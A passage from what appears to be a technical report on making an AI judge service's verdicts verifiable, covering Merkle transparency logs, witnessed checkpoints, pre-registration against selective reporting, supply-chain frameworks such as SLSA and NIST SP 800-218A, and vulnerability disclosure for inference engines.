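The example judge's 1,048,576 verdicts fill a tree with exactly 20 levels above the leaves, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. To prove that the log contains record 700,001, counting from zero, the operator sends the record and 20 digests, p₁ to p₂₀. The reader computes:

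a₀ = H(0x00 ‖ record)

a₁ = H(0x01 ‖ p₁ ‖ a₀)

a₂ = H(0x01 ‖ a₁ ‖ p₂)

a₃ = H(0x01 ‖ a₂ ‖ p₃)

The position determines the order within each pair. Record 700,001 is odd-numbered, so its partner, record 700,000, is on the left. At the next two levels the positions are 350,000 and 175,000, which are even, so the partners are on the right. After 20 steps, a₂₀ must equal the root. The proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, compared with 34 MB for the chain.

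Measured proof sizes match this arithmetic. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a log for AI agents on personal computers, reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 digests, for a log of 10,000 entries.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof doesn't show whether the operator changed some other record. To check that, a reader who saved an old root needs a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with the entire old log.

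Suppose the log had three verdicts when the reader saved the root, and now has six. Let L₁ to L₆ be the leaves and N(x, y) the node above x and y. When the number of leaves isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number. The two roots are therefore:

old root = N(N(L₁, L₂), L₃)

new root = N(N(N(L₁, L₂), N(L₃, L₄)), N(L₅, L₆))

The operator sends four digests: N(L₁, L₂), L₃, L₄ and N(L₅, L₆). The reader combines N(L₁, L₂) with L₃, checks that the result matches the saved root, then computes the new root from all four digests. If the operator had altered verdict 2, N(L₁, L₂) would have changed, so the original value would produce the wrong new root and the altered value would produce the wrong old root.

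For logs slightly larger than the example judge's, a consistency proof needs at most 22 digests, or 704 bytes.

Some programs handle an odd number of leaves by copying the last one. A log of verdicts A, B and C then has the same root as a log of A, B, C and C, so the reader also has to check the number of entries. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), a study of audit records for AI decisions, copies the last leaf in this way and checks each proof against a signed count.

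Bindschaedler and colleagues build a separate tree for every 100 events and chain the roots together. This is simple, but to confirm that nothing has changed since the first batch, a reader has to follow the whole chain, about 10,500 batches for the example judge. One growing tree seems better for a service whose readers check the log only occasionally.

### Checkpoints, split views and witnesses

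The log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint so that it can't later disown the log's root. The example checkpoint in Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* contains the log's name, its size (one entry), its root digest and a signature. If the operator signs two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, anyone who holds both has proof that it cheated.

Checkpoints also limit what an intruder can rewrite. If the example judge issued one every hour, an intruder could alter about 417 recent verdicts before an outsider had a checkpoint that covered them. With a checkpoint every minute, the number falls to about seven.

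A dishonest operator can still present a split view by keeping two logs and showing them to different people. For example, the operator could show an applicant a log in which their proposal scored 4, and show the funding agency one in which it scored 9. Each log is consistent and correctly signed, so every proof passes for both the applicant and the agency. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions. Checking one log at a time detected none of them, but comparing the forks with roots published elsewhere detected all ten.

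The applicant and the agency could compare checkpoints themselves, but they may not know each other, and an attacker who controls one party's network can block the comparison. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that Certificate Transparency's designers recognised the danger and left the method of comparison to later work.

Witnesses automate the comparison, using a procedure described in documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has accepted for each log. When it receives a new one, it checks the consistency proof between the two. If the proof is valid, it replaces the stored checkpoint and signs the new one. An honest witness that has signed the applicant's version will refuse to sign the agency's. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough witness signatures, and they can check the signatures without contacting anyone.

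A witness usually trusts the first checkpoint it receives, so the operator should enrol witnesses before the judge issues its first verdict. Witnesses don't check the entries themselves. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that other parties have to check whether a log's contents are legitimate.

A simple majority of witnesses may not be enough. Suppose readers require three signatures from five witnesses and one witness is dishonest. Two honest witnesses sign the applicant's log, the other two sign the agency's, and the dishonest one signs both. Each version then has three signatures. In general, if readers require M signatures from N witnesses and f of them are dishonest, the operator can collect at most N + f signatures for the two versions together and needs 2M. A split view is therefore impossible when

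2M > N + f

Requiring four of five signatures protects against two dishonest witnesses, but the log can't issue an accepted checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

### Sigstore's log, witness networks and the IETF standard

Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, now exists in two versions. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* introduced the second in October 2025, describing it as cheaper to run and simpler to maintain. The new version adds entries in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for an inclusion proof. Signers have to get trusted timestamps from a separate service. Sigstore's *Releases* lists support for witnesses from November 2025.

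Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default, but has since decided to keep its public service on version 1 for the foreseeable future. It wants to avoid disrupting users twice, because version 2 requires changes to the signing software and the move to post-quantum signatures will require more. Version 2 runs in production for those who choose it.

Sigstore's public log suits a judge service's model releases but not its verdicts, because of the privacy problem described earlier. The operator should run its own verdict log and have outside witnesses sign its checkpoints.

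Finding those witnesses is harder. A 2024 talk published by the cryptology association IACR calls the witness network "the part of a transparency system you can’t build alone". According to transparency.dev, 15 custodians run ArmoredWitness devices, small computers with open hardware and software. But one team at Google is responsible for all the devices, so a cautious reader might count them as a single witness.

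Google also ran witnesses for development and staging in April 2026, but was still preparing one for production. In June, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* listed testing and staging witnesses as available and a production witness as under construction. A judge service can practise with these, but it should recruit its own witnesses for real verdicts. A grant service could ask its auditor, a university and an applicants' association, because each would only need to run a small program and store one checkpoint.

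In June 2026, the IETF published a standard for transparency services, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An issuer sends a signed statement to the service, which checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that a reader can check offline. If the content is secret, the issuer can submit a digest instead. It can also register one statement with several services.

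The architecture suits verdict records well, but it forbids split views without prescribing how to prevent them, so a judge service still has to choose witnesses or another safeguard. The accompanying programming interface, *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May, so software from different suppliers may not yet work together.

### Other ways to protect the log

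An operator could protect the verdicts with tools it may already have, but each requires the reader to trust someone different.

| Method | Whom or what the reader has to trust | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud audit log | The cloud provider | Change scores inside its own software, which the log doesn't record |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider and whoever set the retention period | Keep a second store with different verdicts |
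| Timestamp authority | The authority | Timestamp two versions and show only one |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Log a false verdict |
| Blockchain anchoring | The blockchain, and whoever says which entries belong to the operator | Log a false verdict, or withhold the records behind a root |

AWS CloudTrail signs digests of its log files, but it records calls to Amazon's services, not what a judge read or wrote. It is a useful addition to a verdict log because it can show, for example, that someone deleted a database.

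Blockchain anchoring means writing each batch's root to a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation this needed on a test network and projected that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The cost depends on the number of roots, so a judge service that anchored once an hour would pay about $165 a day on Ethereum, or about six cents on the cheaper network. Fees can change a lot, and the cheaper networks often depend on one company to process transactions.

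A blockchain makes sense for a judge service mainly when rival organisations can't agree on a witness. Judge services usually know their users in advance and can agree on witnesses with them. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand, but this overstates the blockchain's advantage. The reader still has to learn from somewhere which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and an operator could give two readers different accounts. They also did not test their system against timestamps or witnessed logs.

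### When a verdict counts as stored

Many programs return a result immediately and write the log entry in the background. If the machine crashes in between, the reader has a score with no record. An insider who sees a low score from the judge could also exploit this gap by cutting the power before the record reaches the disk.

Beshane measured how much closing the gap slows the program. The program checks each request against a policy, writes a record and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable, meaning that it should survive a crash. On an Apple M4 Pro with four workers, the program handled 27,193 requests per second when it didn't wait for the disk, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 242 per second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding workers didn't help, because records have to enter the log one at a time. With a single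 worker the delay was about 4 milliseconds.

The example judge issues 10,000 verdicts a day, far fewer than the almost 21 million that 242 per second would allow, so it should always wait for the disk before releasing a score. Beshane's guarantee depends on the disk having saved the data when it reports success. It also covers only one machine, so the service should wait for a second machine to confirm that it has a copy.

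The other systems' figures measure different things, so they can't serve as a ranking, but all of them exceed what the example judge needs.

| System | Records per second | Delay | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | About 242 | 16 ms | One machine, four workers |
| Zhang | About 400 | Under 1.3 ms | Permission check and log entry on one machine |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Not reported | 0.05 ms | Hashing and batching, without the network |
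| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | 61.6 | 26.8 s for the slowest 1% | 314 machines uploading to one service |

The projects handle logging failures differently. Seyedkazemi Ardebili holds that recording must never stall the agent, so NovaFabric drops events when its local storage is full. Beshane's program stops accepting requests if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap. Beshane's choice is right for a judge, because a period of unlogged grading gives the operator an excuse for any missing verdict, while a delayed grade is usually just a nuisance.

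If a caller repeats a request, Beshane's program returns the original decision without adding a record. It rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content. After a crash, it removes only an unfinished last record, and it rejects the log if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. Reopening and sorting 100,000 records took about one second, so the example judge's log should take about ten seconds.

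Beshane built the program after the published performance claims for an earlier version could not be reproduced with the released code. The new measurements are more credible because they come with hashes of the source code and raw data, but they cover only one computer and one simple policy.

Zhang's system protects against tampering by the AI agents it records, but someone with full control of the machine can rewrite the database and rebuild the tree. In a judge service, the operator has that control, so the log needs outside witnesses however well its software works.

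### False, missing and selected verdicts

A log preserves false entries as well as true ones. Brömme points out that a compromised recorder could suppress the real event and commit to a harmless substitute. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Readers therefore still need the hardware evidence, proofs or reruns described earlier. A correction to a logged verdict has to be a new entry.

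A log also can't reveal a verdict that never entered it. Bindschaedler and colleagues can detect a missing batch, but not an event that someone suppressed before the batch closed. Systems also miss events when nobody is tampering with them. NovaFabric recorded every expected model call in its tests, but only about 65% of all the evidence types that its ten test scenarios required.

Requiring a receipt before a score counts partly solves this problem. If a payment system rejects every score that lacks an inclusion proof and a witnessed checkpoint, an unlogged high score can't earn a payment, but the operator can still hide a low score by not logging it.

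Sequence numbers make it harder to hide a verdict if the gateway assigns them before grading starts. The gateway should immediately send the graded party a signed arrival receipt with the number. If no verdict follows by the deadline, the graded party can prove that one is missing. The operator might fill the gap with a "cancelled" record, so an auditor should check how often cancellations occur and whose answers they affect. Brömme adds that checking a log for completeness requires an independent list of what it should contain. A funding agency that received 400 proposals, for example, can check that there are 400 verdicts.

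Selective reporting is harder to prevent because every reported verdict may be genuine. Suppose a laboratory uses the example judge to grade its own model on a benchmark, and the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the laboratory runs the benchmark 20 times and publishes only the best score, that score should exceed the true average by about 0.37 points. Accepting only one verdict per request doesn't help, because each run consists of new requests.

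Registering a judge's run before it starts commits the laboratory to a plan. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

1. **Register.** The operator logs the digests of the judge, the configuration and the model under test. The entry also states the number of runs, the rule for combining their scores and a deadline.
2. **Witness.** Enough witnesses sign a checkpoint that includes the registration.
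3. **Choose.** The reader, or someone the reader trusts, then picks the questions and the one-time values from which the judge derives its random seeds.
4. **Grade.** The gateway numbers each answer on arrival. The service stores and logs every verdict before releasing the score.
5. **Accept.** The reader accepts the combined result only if every registered run has an outcome in the log. A run without an outcome by the deadline counts as failed.

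Choosing the questions after registration matters because the laboratory could otherwise test its models on them in private first. If the judge's weights are public, anyone can run it outside the service, try 20 versions of a model and register only the best, and no log would show the other 19. With fresh questions, the registered version is scored again on questions that weren't used to select it. Readers also need to see all of a laboratory's registrations, since it could register 20 runs and mention only one. The log should therefore let readers search registrations by organisation, and the service should verify who is registering.

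The receipt should contain an inclusion proof. Certificate Transparency originally let a log return a signed promise to add an entry within a set time, which avoids delay but leaves the reader to check later whether the entry was added in time. Rekor v2 makes signers wait a few seconds for the proof, and Birkholz and colleagues require a service to register a statement before releasing its receipt. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a score that decides a grant.

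### Deletion and retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but nobody can remove a record from an append-only log. The service can reconcile the two by keeping personal data out of the log. To delete an answer, it erases the answer, the judge's output, their salts and the secret one-time value, so the log keeps only digests that nobody can test against a guess.

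Encryption can make deletion easier, because destroying a key makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, including backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so the operator can derive a deleted event key again. To delete one event, the operator has to secure the other 99 events in the batch under new keys and then destroy the batch key. A separate random key for each verdict seems simpler for a judge service. Keys for all 1,048,576 verdicts would take only about 34 MB, but the operator must also be able to delete each key from its backups.

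Whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. The exact time of a submission might identify someone if only one person applied that day. Records should never contain the graded party's name, and the operator may need to round the published times.

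A dishonest operator could use a deletion request as an excuse to destroy evidence of a false verdict. The service should log each deletion with its date and legal reason, and should not delete material that is part of an open dispute. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims.

Other rules set a minimum period. According to Zhang, Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Zhang expected the rules for these systems to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Six months of the example judge's records would take up only about 1.1 GB, so storage is no reason to delete them early. The operator should keep them for at least as long as anyone can contest a verdict.

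A judge service should give each reader the record, its inclusion proof and the witnessed checkpoint in one file, so that the reader can still verify the verdict after the service has closed. Sigstore likewise advises users of Rekor v2 to store the inclusion proof beside the signed file, since it plans to retire old logs as new ones open.

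## How the requirements map onto supply-chain security frameworks

Customers and auditors assessing a judge service's security will usually ask which published frameworks it follows. The operator can reuse some of the evidence those frameworks require, because engine developers and model stores already produce it. But most of the frameworks deal with how a file is made, so they don't cover the rubric, settings and verdicts, which come later.

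### SLSA and in-toto

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for detecting tampering between a program's source code and its users. Google based it on an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg, released it in 2021 and soon donated it to OpenSSF, according to the company's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*. The SLSA project announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

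SLSA version 1.2 has a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and store code, and a Build Track, which covers how a platform turns the code into a package. The Build Track ranks platforms by how hard it is to forge the provenance attestation that accompanies a package. At Level 1, the platform must record who built the package, by what process and from what main inputs. The record can be unsigned, so it helps people find mistakes but does not stop an attacker from forging it. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which makes later changes to the package detectable. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps, so a forger would have to exploit a flaw in the platform itself.

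To demonstrate a level, the operator needs a provenance attestation that identifies the package by its digest, and an assessment of the platform that signed the attestation. The operator must also decide in advance which platform and source repository to expect, just as it must name the expected signer of a manifest.

SLSA recommends writing provenance in the format of in-toto, a general framework for signed claims about the steps of software production. Unlike SLSA, in-toto has no levels. The owner of a project signs a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one, and whoever performs a step signs a statement of its inputs and outputs. A verifier checks that the authorized party signed each statement and that each step started from the files the previous one produced. For the example judge, the steps might be training, quantization and packaging, and the check would fail if someone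 replaced the weights between two steps. OMS manifests also use in-toto's statement format, and CoSAI suggests using a manifest's root digest to refer to the whole model in SLSA documents.

### The build level of the inference engine

The inference engine's container image can reach Level 3, the highest in the Build Track. According to SLSA, developers have had ready-made Level 3 builders for containers on GitHub Actions since 2023. In *Proven, not promised*, Chainguard claims Level 3 for its own container images and lets customers check the signed provenance with standard tools. The example judge's operator could build its own image in four steps.

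1. The operator stores the build instructions and the exact version of every package in a code repository.
2. A hosted platform creates a fresh environment, downloads the packages and compiles the engine. Compiling code for a GPU doesn't require a GPU, so an ordinary hosted machine will do.
3. The platform's control plane, which the build steps can't alter, records the image's digest, the repository, the code revision and every parameter that the operator supplied. It then signs the record.
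4. Before the cluster starts the engine, it checks the signature and compares the platform, repository and digest with the expected values.

Two shortcuts can disqualify the operator from Level 3. Engineers like to reuse intermediate results from earlier builds because compiling an engine takes a long time, but a Level 3 platform has to prevent one build from planting false results for another. Some operators also connect their own machines to a hosted platform. If those machines generate the provenance, they have to meet the Level 3 requirements too.

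A Level 3 engine can still contain malicious or faulty code. The platform only has to make its best effort to list the packages that went into the build, and the build may download more while it runs. The level also applies to a single build, so a Level 3 image can contain a library with no provenance. A version of vLLM with the video flaw would be just as vulnerable after a Level 3 build. Level 3 provenance would probably have described October's malicious LiteLLM release accurately, because the attackers used the engineers' own accounts.

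Two more SLSA tracks would narrow these gaps. According to SLSA's *Tracks*, a Dependency Track would require a signed record of each outside package as it arrives, and a Build Environment Track would use hardware measurements to detect tampering with the build machines. At the Dependency Track's highest level, a hostile package couldn't falsify its own record. Both tracks are still working drafts, and SLSA warns that the Build Environment requirements may change significantly, so a contract shouldn't depend on either track yet.

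### Training and quantization as builds

Google argued in 2023 that training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency, so SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning. It conceded that describing datasets and pretrained models would take more work, and the ready-made platforms it recommended were for training without GPUs. Google's later white paper, however, reports that higher build levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training takes a long time, uses a lot of resources and is difficult to sandbox. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 were still discussing applying SLSA to AI as a new idea. One suggestion was to issue signed statements for individual training steps.

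The first obstacle is the isolation rule, which at Level 3 requires every build to run in a fresh environment that no earlier build can influence. Training a judge with 70 billion parameters can take weeks, and after an interruption it resumes from a saved copy of the unfinished weights. Someone who replaces that copy changes the finished judge. Google's white paper recommends signing every saved copy when several teams share the training machines, but Google's signing library leaves this off by default because it can slow training down.

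Training is also practically impossible to repeat exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that engineers can in principle regenerate a software build's logs by running the build again, but can't reconstruct a model's provenance after the fact. If the developer forgets to record a dataset, the gap may be permanent. SLSA doesn't require repeatable builds, but without them an outsider can't independently check the platform's account of the build.

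The best-effort rule for dependencies is also a bigger problem for a judge model than for ordinary software. An engineer who doubts a listed library can read its source code, but nobody can tell what a judge rewards by reading its weights. The preference data largely determines what the judge rewards, yet a provenance attestation that left out a poisoned dataset could still qualify for Level 3.

A stricter system is possible if the developer gives up flexibility. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept that trains models in a controlled environment, hashes the data, model and test results, and signs the record. Users can't run their own training code, because it could bypass the recording, so they have to choose from pre-approved workflows for classification and regression in TensorFlow, an older machine-learning library. Those workflows wouldn't be enough to train the example judge.

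For a trained judge, Level 2 with a complete list of datasets and base models seems a better goal than Level 3 with an incomplete one.

Quantization fits the build model better because it is a shorter process that takes a few files and produces one. A hosted platform with enough disk space could perform it at SLSA Level 3, but the provenance might still not let an outsider repeat the conversion. Calibration data counts as a dependency, so the platform might not list it. Floating-point contraction is harder to capture because it is set when the quantizing program is compiled and isn't a parameter of the quantization itself. Liu and Tsai point out that a digest of the program identifies it but doesn't show an outsider how to compile an equivalent one. An operator who wants repeatable quantization should therefore require the provenance to record the calibration data and the contraction setting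 by name, instead of asking for an SLSA level.

### NIST's framework, AI profile and control overlays

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published as SP 800-218, groups its practices for software producers into four areas: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Version 1.1 was published in February 2022, and a draft of version 1.2 followed in December 2025. The SSDF has no levels and leaves the choice of evidence mostly to the producer, so an auditor may receive anything from a written policy to a signed file. The auditor should prefer evidence that a program can check. SLSA's levels are meant partly to measure progress towards the SSDF. The engine's provenance can support the SSDF practice of archiving each release with its provenance data.

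SP 800-218A, from July 2024, adapts the SSDF to generative AI. It adds protection of model weights and training data against unauthorized changes and recommends that developers provide digests or signatures for their models. It covers development, including building a model into other software, but not the deployment or operation of AI systems. So the example judge's developer can follow it closely, but the operator will find little in it about grading.

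NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for whole information systems, including systems in operation. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to write overlays for AI. It was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Contracts and older guidance may therefore use either name.

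The project has five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. None of them is a judge service. The overlay for generative assistants is probably the closest match for a judge that writes text, and the overlay for predictive models is probably closest for a reward model that returns a number.

NIST has so far published a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay. NIST (2026) plans to include the outline's content in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. As of its October update, the project's page listed no public draft of any overlay. NIST also described a mapping between SP 800-53 controls and the practices in SP 800-218A as pending. Nobody can yet check an operator's claim to comply with the overlays, but an auditor can already test the underlying controls, which are final.

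### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI's three maturity levels differ in how much a signature reveals about a model. At Level 1, a signature ties the model's files to a signer without describing what they contain. At Level 2, signatures link each model to the ones it came from. The example judge would need the base model's signature and the developer's signatures on the trained judge and the 4-bit copy, with each of the developer's signatures referring to the previous model's digest. At Level 3, signed statements also describe the training process and the model's properties in a standard form, so a program can check them against an organisation's rules.

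A judge developer can't reach the higher levels alone. If the base model's publisher signs only the files, the judge's training record won't cover how the base model was trained. CoSAI expects models to combine components at different levels and recommends running whatever partial checks are still possible. That is reasonable as long as the operator records what is missing. Otherwise, a reader might assume "Level 3" also covers the base model, even though nobody disclosed its training data.

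CoSAI's governing board approved the levels in September 2025 as a "Non-Standards Track Work Product". The levels are industry guidance, with short descriptions and no test for whether an organisation has reached one. An auditor should ask for the signatures themselves, since a claimed level is only the organisation's description of itself.

### Bills of materials and the IETF draft

A software bill of materials is a detailed inventory of a program's components, used for tasks such as finding known flaws. SLSA provenance describes the build process in less detail. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats have AI extensions that add models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. If a tokenizer library has a flaw, an operator with up-to-date inventories can find every affected judge with one search.

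Both formats are formal standards, but the standardized versions don't always cover AI. The standards body Ecma International published CycloneDX 1.6, which includes the machine-learning extension, as ECMA-424 in 2024. CoSAI cites SPDX as ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but the AI profile was only added in SPDX 3.0 in 2024. A supplier who offers "ISO-standard SPDX" may therefore mean a format with no fields for training data.

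An inventory can also be wrong. Most inventories describe what the producer intended to ship, but someone reading a judge's verdicts wants to know what was running. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes kBs-aibom, a tool that generates CycloneDX inventories of running inference services and evaluation harnesses. It marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and indicates where the evidence is. These labels are especially relevant to a judge service because they separate what the operator claims from what the tool observed. The tool does not record individual verdicts.

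*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and proposes signing every model output. The framework covers training data, weights, quantization and deployment, and ties each output to its model version, training data and deployment configuration. This is close to the verdict statement, although the abstract doesn't mention the input.

The proposal has little standing because it is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF without its endorsement. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, submitted it in March 2026, aiming to make it a standard. The first version was due to expire on 2 October, and Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

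The draft also has a technical weakness. It checks a quantized model against an allowed error for each layer, and Liu and Tsai warn that a small targeted edit can evade this kind of check.

### Enforcing the rules with a promotion gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model, adapter or package must pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it.

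The gate takes the files and two sets of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, main settings, hardware and logs of the training run. Release claims cover the model's digest, file format, any embedded code, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs. The training claims use the in-toto format with Sigstore signatures, and the release claims form a CycloneDX inventory.

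The gate then applies its policy, first rejecting unsafe file formats, verifying any signatures and provenance, and scanning the files for malicious code. If the organisation has a sandbox, the gate can also use evidence from a trial run, such as an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the model and writes a machine-readable record of the reasons.

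Suppose the example judge's operator receives a 4-bit copy in the safetensors format with a valid signature from the developer, but without the digest of its calibration matrix. A policy requiring this digest would quarantine the copy, and the record would show that the digest was missing. The developer could then supply it, or someone at the operator could approve an exception. The claim about permissions is also useful for a judge, because the gate can refuse an engine image declared as needing outbound network access.

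Tan and colleagues have published a four-page position paper that describes a planned evaluation but has no results yet. They intend to test the gate against a compromised package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They define coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one policy fires. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so coverage will mean little without the rate of false alarms on clean models, which they also plan to measure. They accept that static checks can't reliably find backdoors.

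A deployment gate also doesn't check changes made after deployment. If the operator can edit the rubric on a running service, the judge can end up running in a configuration the gate never checked. The operator should therefore submit the rubric and settings to the gate as part of the judge, and resubmit the judge for every change.

### The requirements beside the frameworks

In the table below, PS and RV refer to practices in the SSDF, and the other two-letter codes refer to controls in SP 800-53.

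| Requirement | Closest framework clause | Evidence to demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | CoSAI Level 1; PS.2 (release integrity) | The developer's and operator's manifests, with the expected signers | No rule that the rubric and settings must be included |
| Build provenance of the engine | SLSA Build Level 3 | Signed provenance with the image digest, platform and code revision | The list of dependencies may be incomplete |
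| Check at load | CoSAI's advice to verify just before use; SI-7 (integrity) | A test in which the judge refuses to start with an altered file | No rule that the loader must hash the same bytes it loads |
| Key custody | SC-12 (key management); SLSA Build Level 3 | The KMS policy and log, and a test with a revoked key | SLSA covers only the key that signs provenance |
| Isolation | SC-39 (process isolation); SC-4 (shared resources) | Results of the isolation tests described earlier | No specific tests for prompt caches or GPU memory |
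| Verdict binding | AU-10 (non-repudiation); Sharif's draft | A complete verdict statement, with remote attestation or an auditor's rerun | A signature doesn't prove which judge ran, and the draft isn't a standard |
| Log | AU-9 (protection of audit information) | An inclusion proof and a witnessed checkpoint | No requirement for outside witnesses |
| Flaw handling | RV.1 to RV.3; SI-2 (flaw remediation) | Dated records of each flaw, the affected versions and the repair | No rule for verdicts already issued |

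### Whether compliance is enough

The example judge's operator could have Level 3 provenance for the engine, a CoSAI Level 3 record for the weights, a complete bill of materials and documented SSDF practices, and still add a sentence to the rubric that favours one applicant. All of this evidence would remain valid, because the frameworks don't require any of it to cover the rubric as the judge reads it. Of the six ways to falsify a good judge's verdict, these frameworks directly address only swapped weights and, in part, stolen keys.

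SLSA's threat list states that the framework doesn't address attacks on software in use and offers no solution for malicious closed-source producers. An operator with a stake in the scores may be such a producer.

Some of the frameworks' recommendations also apply at run time. CoSAI advises verifying signatures just before use, including in hosted services, so its advice covers a judge's weights when the judge starts. SP 800-218A focuses mainly on development, but it also recommends logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs to detect security and performance problems. These logs would help an investigator, though the recommendation doesn't require that outsiders be able to check them.

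Google's Binary Authorization for Borg also prevents any one person from changing the configuration of a running service. If an operator kept the rubric in such a configuration, a dishonest employee couldn't edit it alone. SLSA grew out of this system, but neither of its current tracks includes an equivalent rule for running services. Operators should still adopt the rule, because it takes little effort and protects the part of a judge that is easiest to change.

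SP 800-53 has the broadest coverage of these frameworks, with controls for access, keys, isolation and logs throughout a system's operation. But its controls mainly protect an organisation against people acting without authorization, and the organisation decides who is authorized. AU-9, for example, requires the operator to protect its log from unauthorized changes. A manager with permission to rewrite the log could do so without breaking that rule. An operator can therefore comply fully and still give little assurance to a reader who distrusts the operator.

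SLSA suggests that customers write a required level into their contracts or ask for certification by an independent auditor. For a judge service, the contract should also specify the run-time evidence in the table and give the customer's auditor the right to test it without advance notice.

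## Reporting and repairing flaws in the serving stack

Auditors who test a judge service will sometimes find a flaw in it, and security researchers will find others in the engine or loader it runs on. Whoever finds a flaw has to report it to someone who can fix the software, ideally before attackers learn about it. The operator then has to install the fix and work out which verdicts the flaw could have changed.

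### From private report to public advisory

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it before anyone publishes it. For vendors, the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes how that serving engine's developers handle reports. The whole process, including the parts outside the project, has eight stages.

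1. **Private report.** The finder reports the flaw through a private channel. vLLM uses the security form on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and asks people not to disclose flaws in its chat channel.
2. **Confirmation.** vLLM's vulnerability management team checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
3. **Number and score.** An authorized organisation gives the flaw a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10.
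4. **Embargo.** The finder and the maintainers keep the details secret while they prepare a fix, often for up to 90 days.
5. **Fix.** The maintainers release a corrected version.
6. **Advisory.** They publish a description of the flaw and its impact. vLLM tries to keep the time between the first public information and the release as short as possible.
7. **Statement of who is affected.** Suppliers whose products contain the software can publish a VEX statement (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). It marks each product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation, in a form that a program can read.
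8. **Listing as exploited.** If attackers use the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA can add it to its public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

A judge's operator usually learns of a flaw from the advisory, at the same time as attackers. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that vLLM would warn some users in advance, but only distributors of open-source operating systems were eligible at that time. The operator should therefore rehearse testing, signing and deploying a corrected engine until the whole process takes less than a day.

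An embargo works only while nobody else finds the same flaw. The research group Antiproof reported several flaws in the inference engine SGLang to its maintainers on 10 March 2026. According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the company Orca Security had found one of them independently and published it the next day. If two groups can find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker may have found it too. This is a reason to keep embargoes short.

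The severity score doesn't reflect how a particular judge uses the software. Orca Security scored two of the SGLang flaws it reported at 9.8 out of 10, but noted that the score applies only when the affected features are on. An operator with both features off could publish a VEX statement marking the judge as "not affected". The LiteLLM redirection flaw showed that low scores need the same scrutiny.

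VEX also covers only software, not its past outputs. A reader with an old verdict needs to know whether the judge was vulnerable when it issued that verdict, so the operator should add to its statement the dates when the judge was vulnerable and the affected configuration digests.

### ShadowMQ in six inference engines

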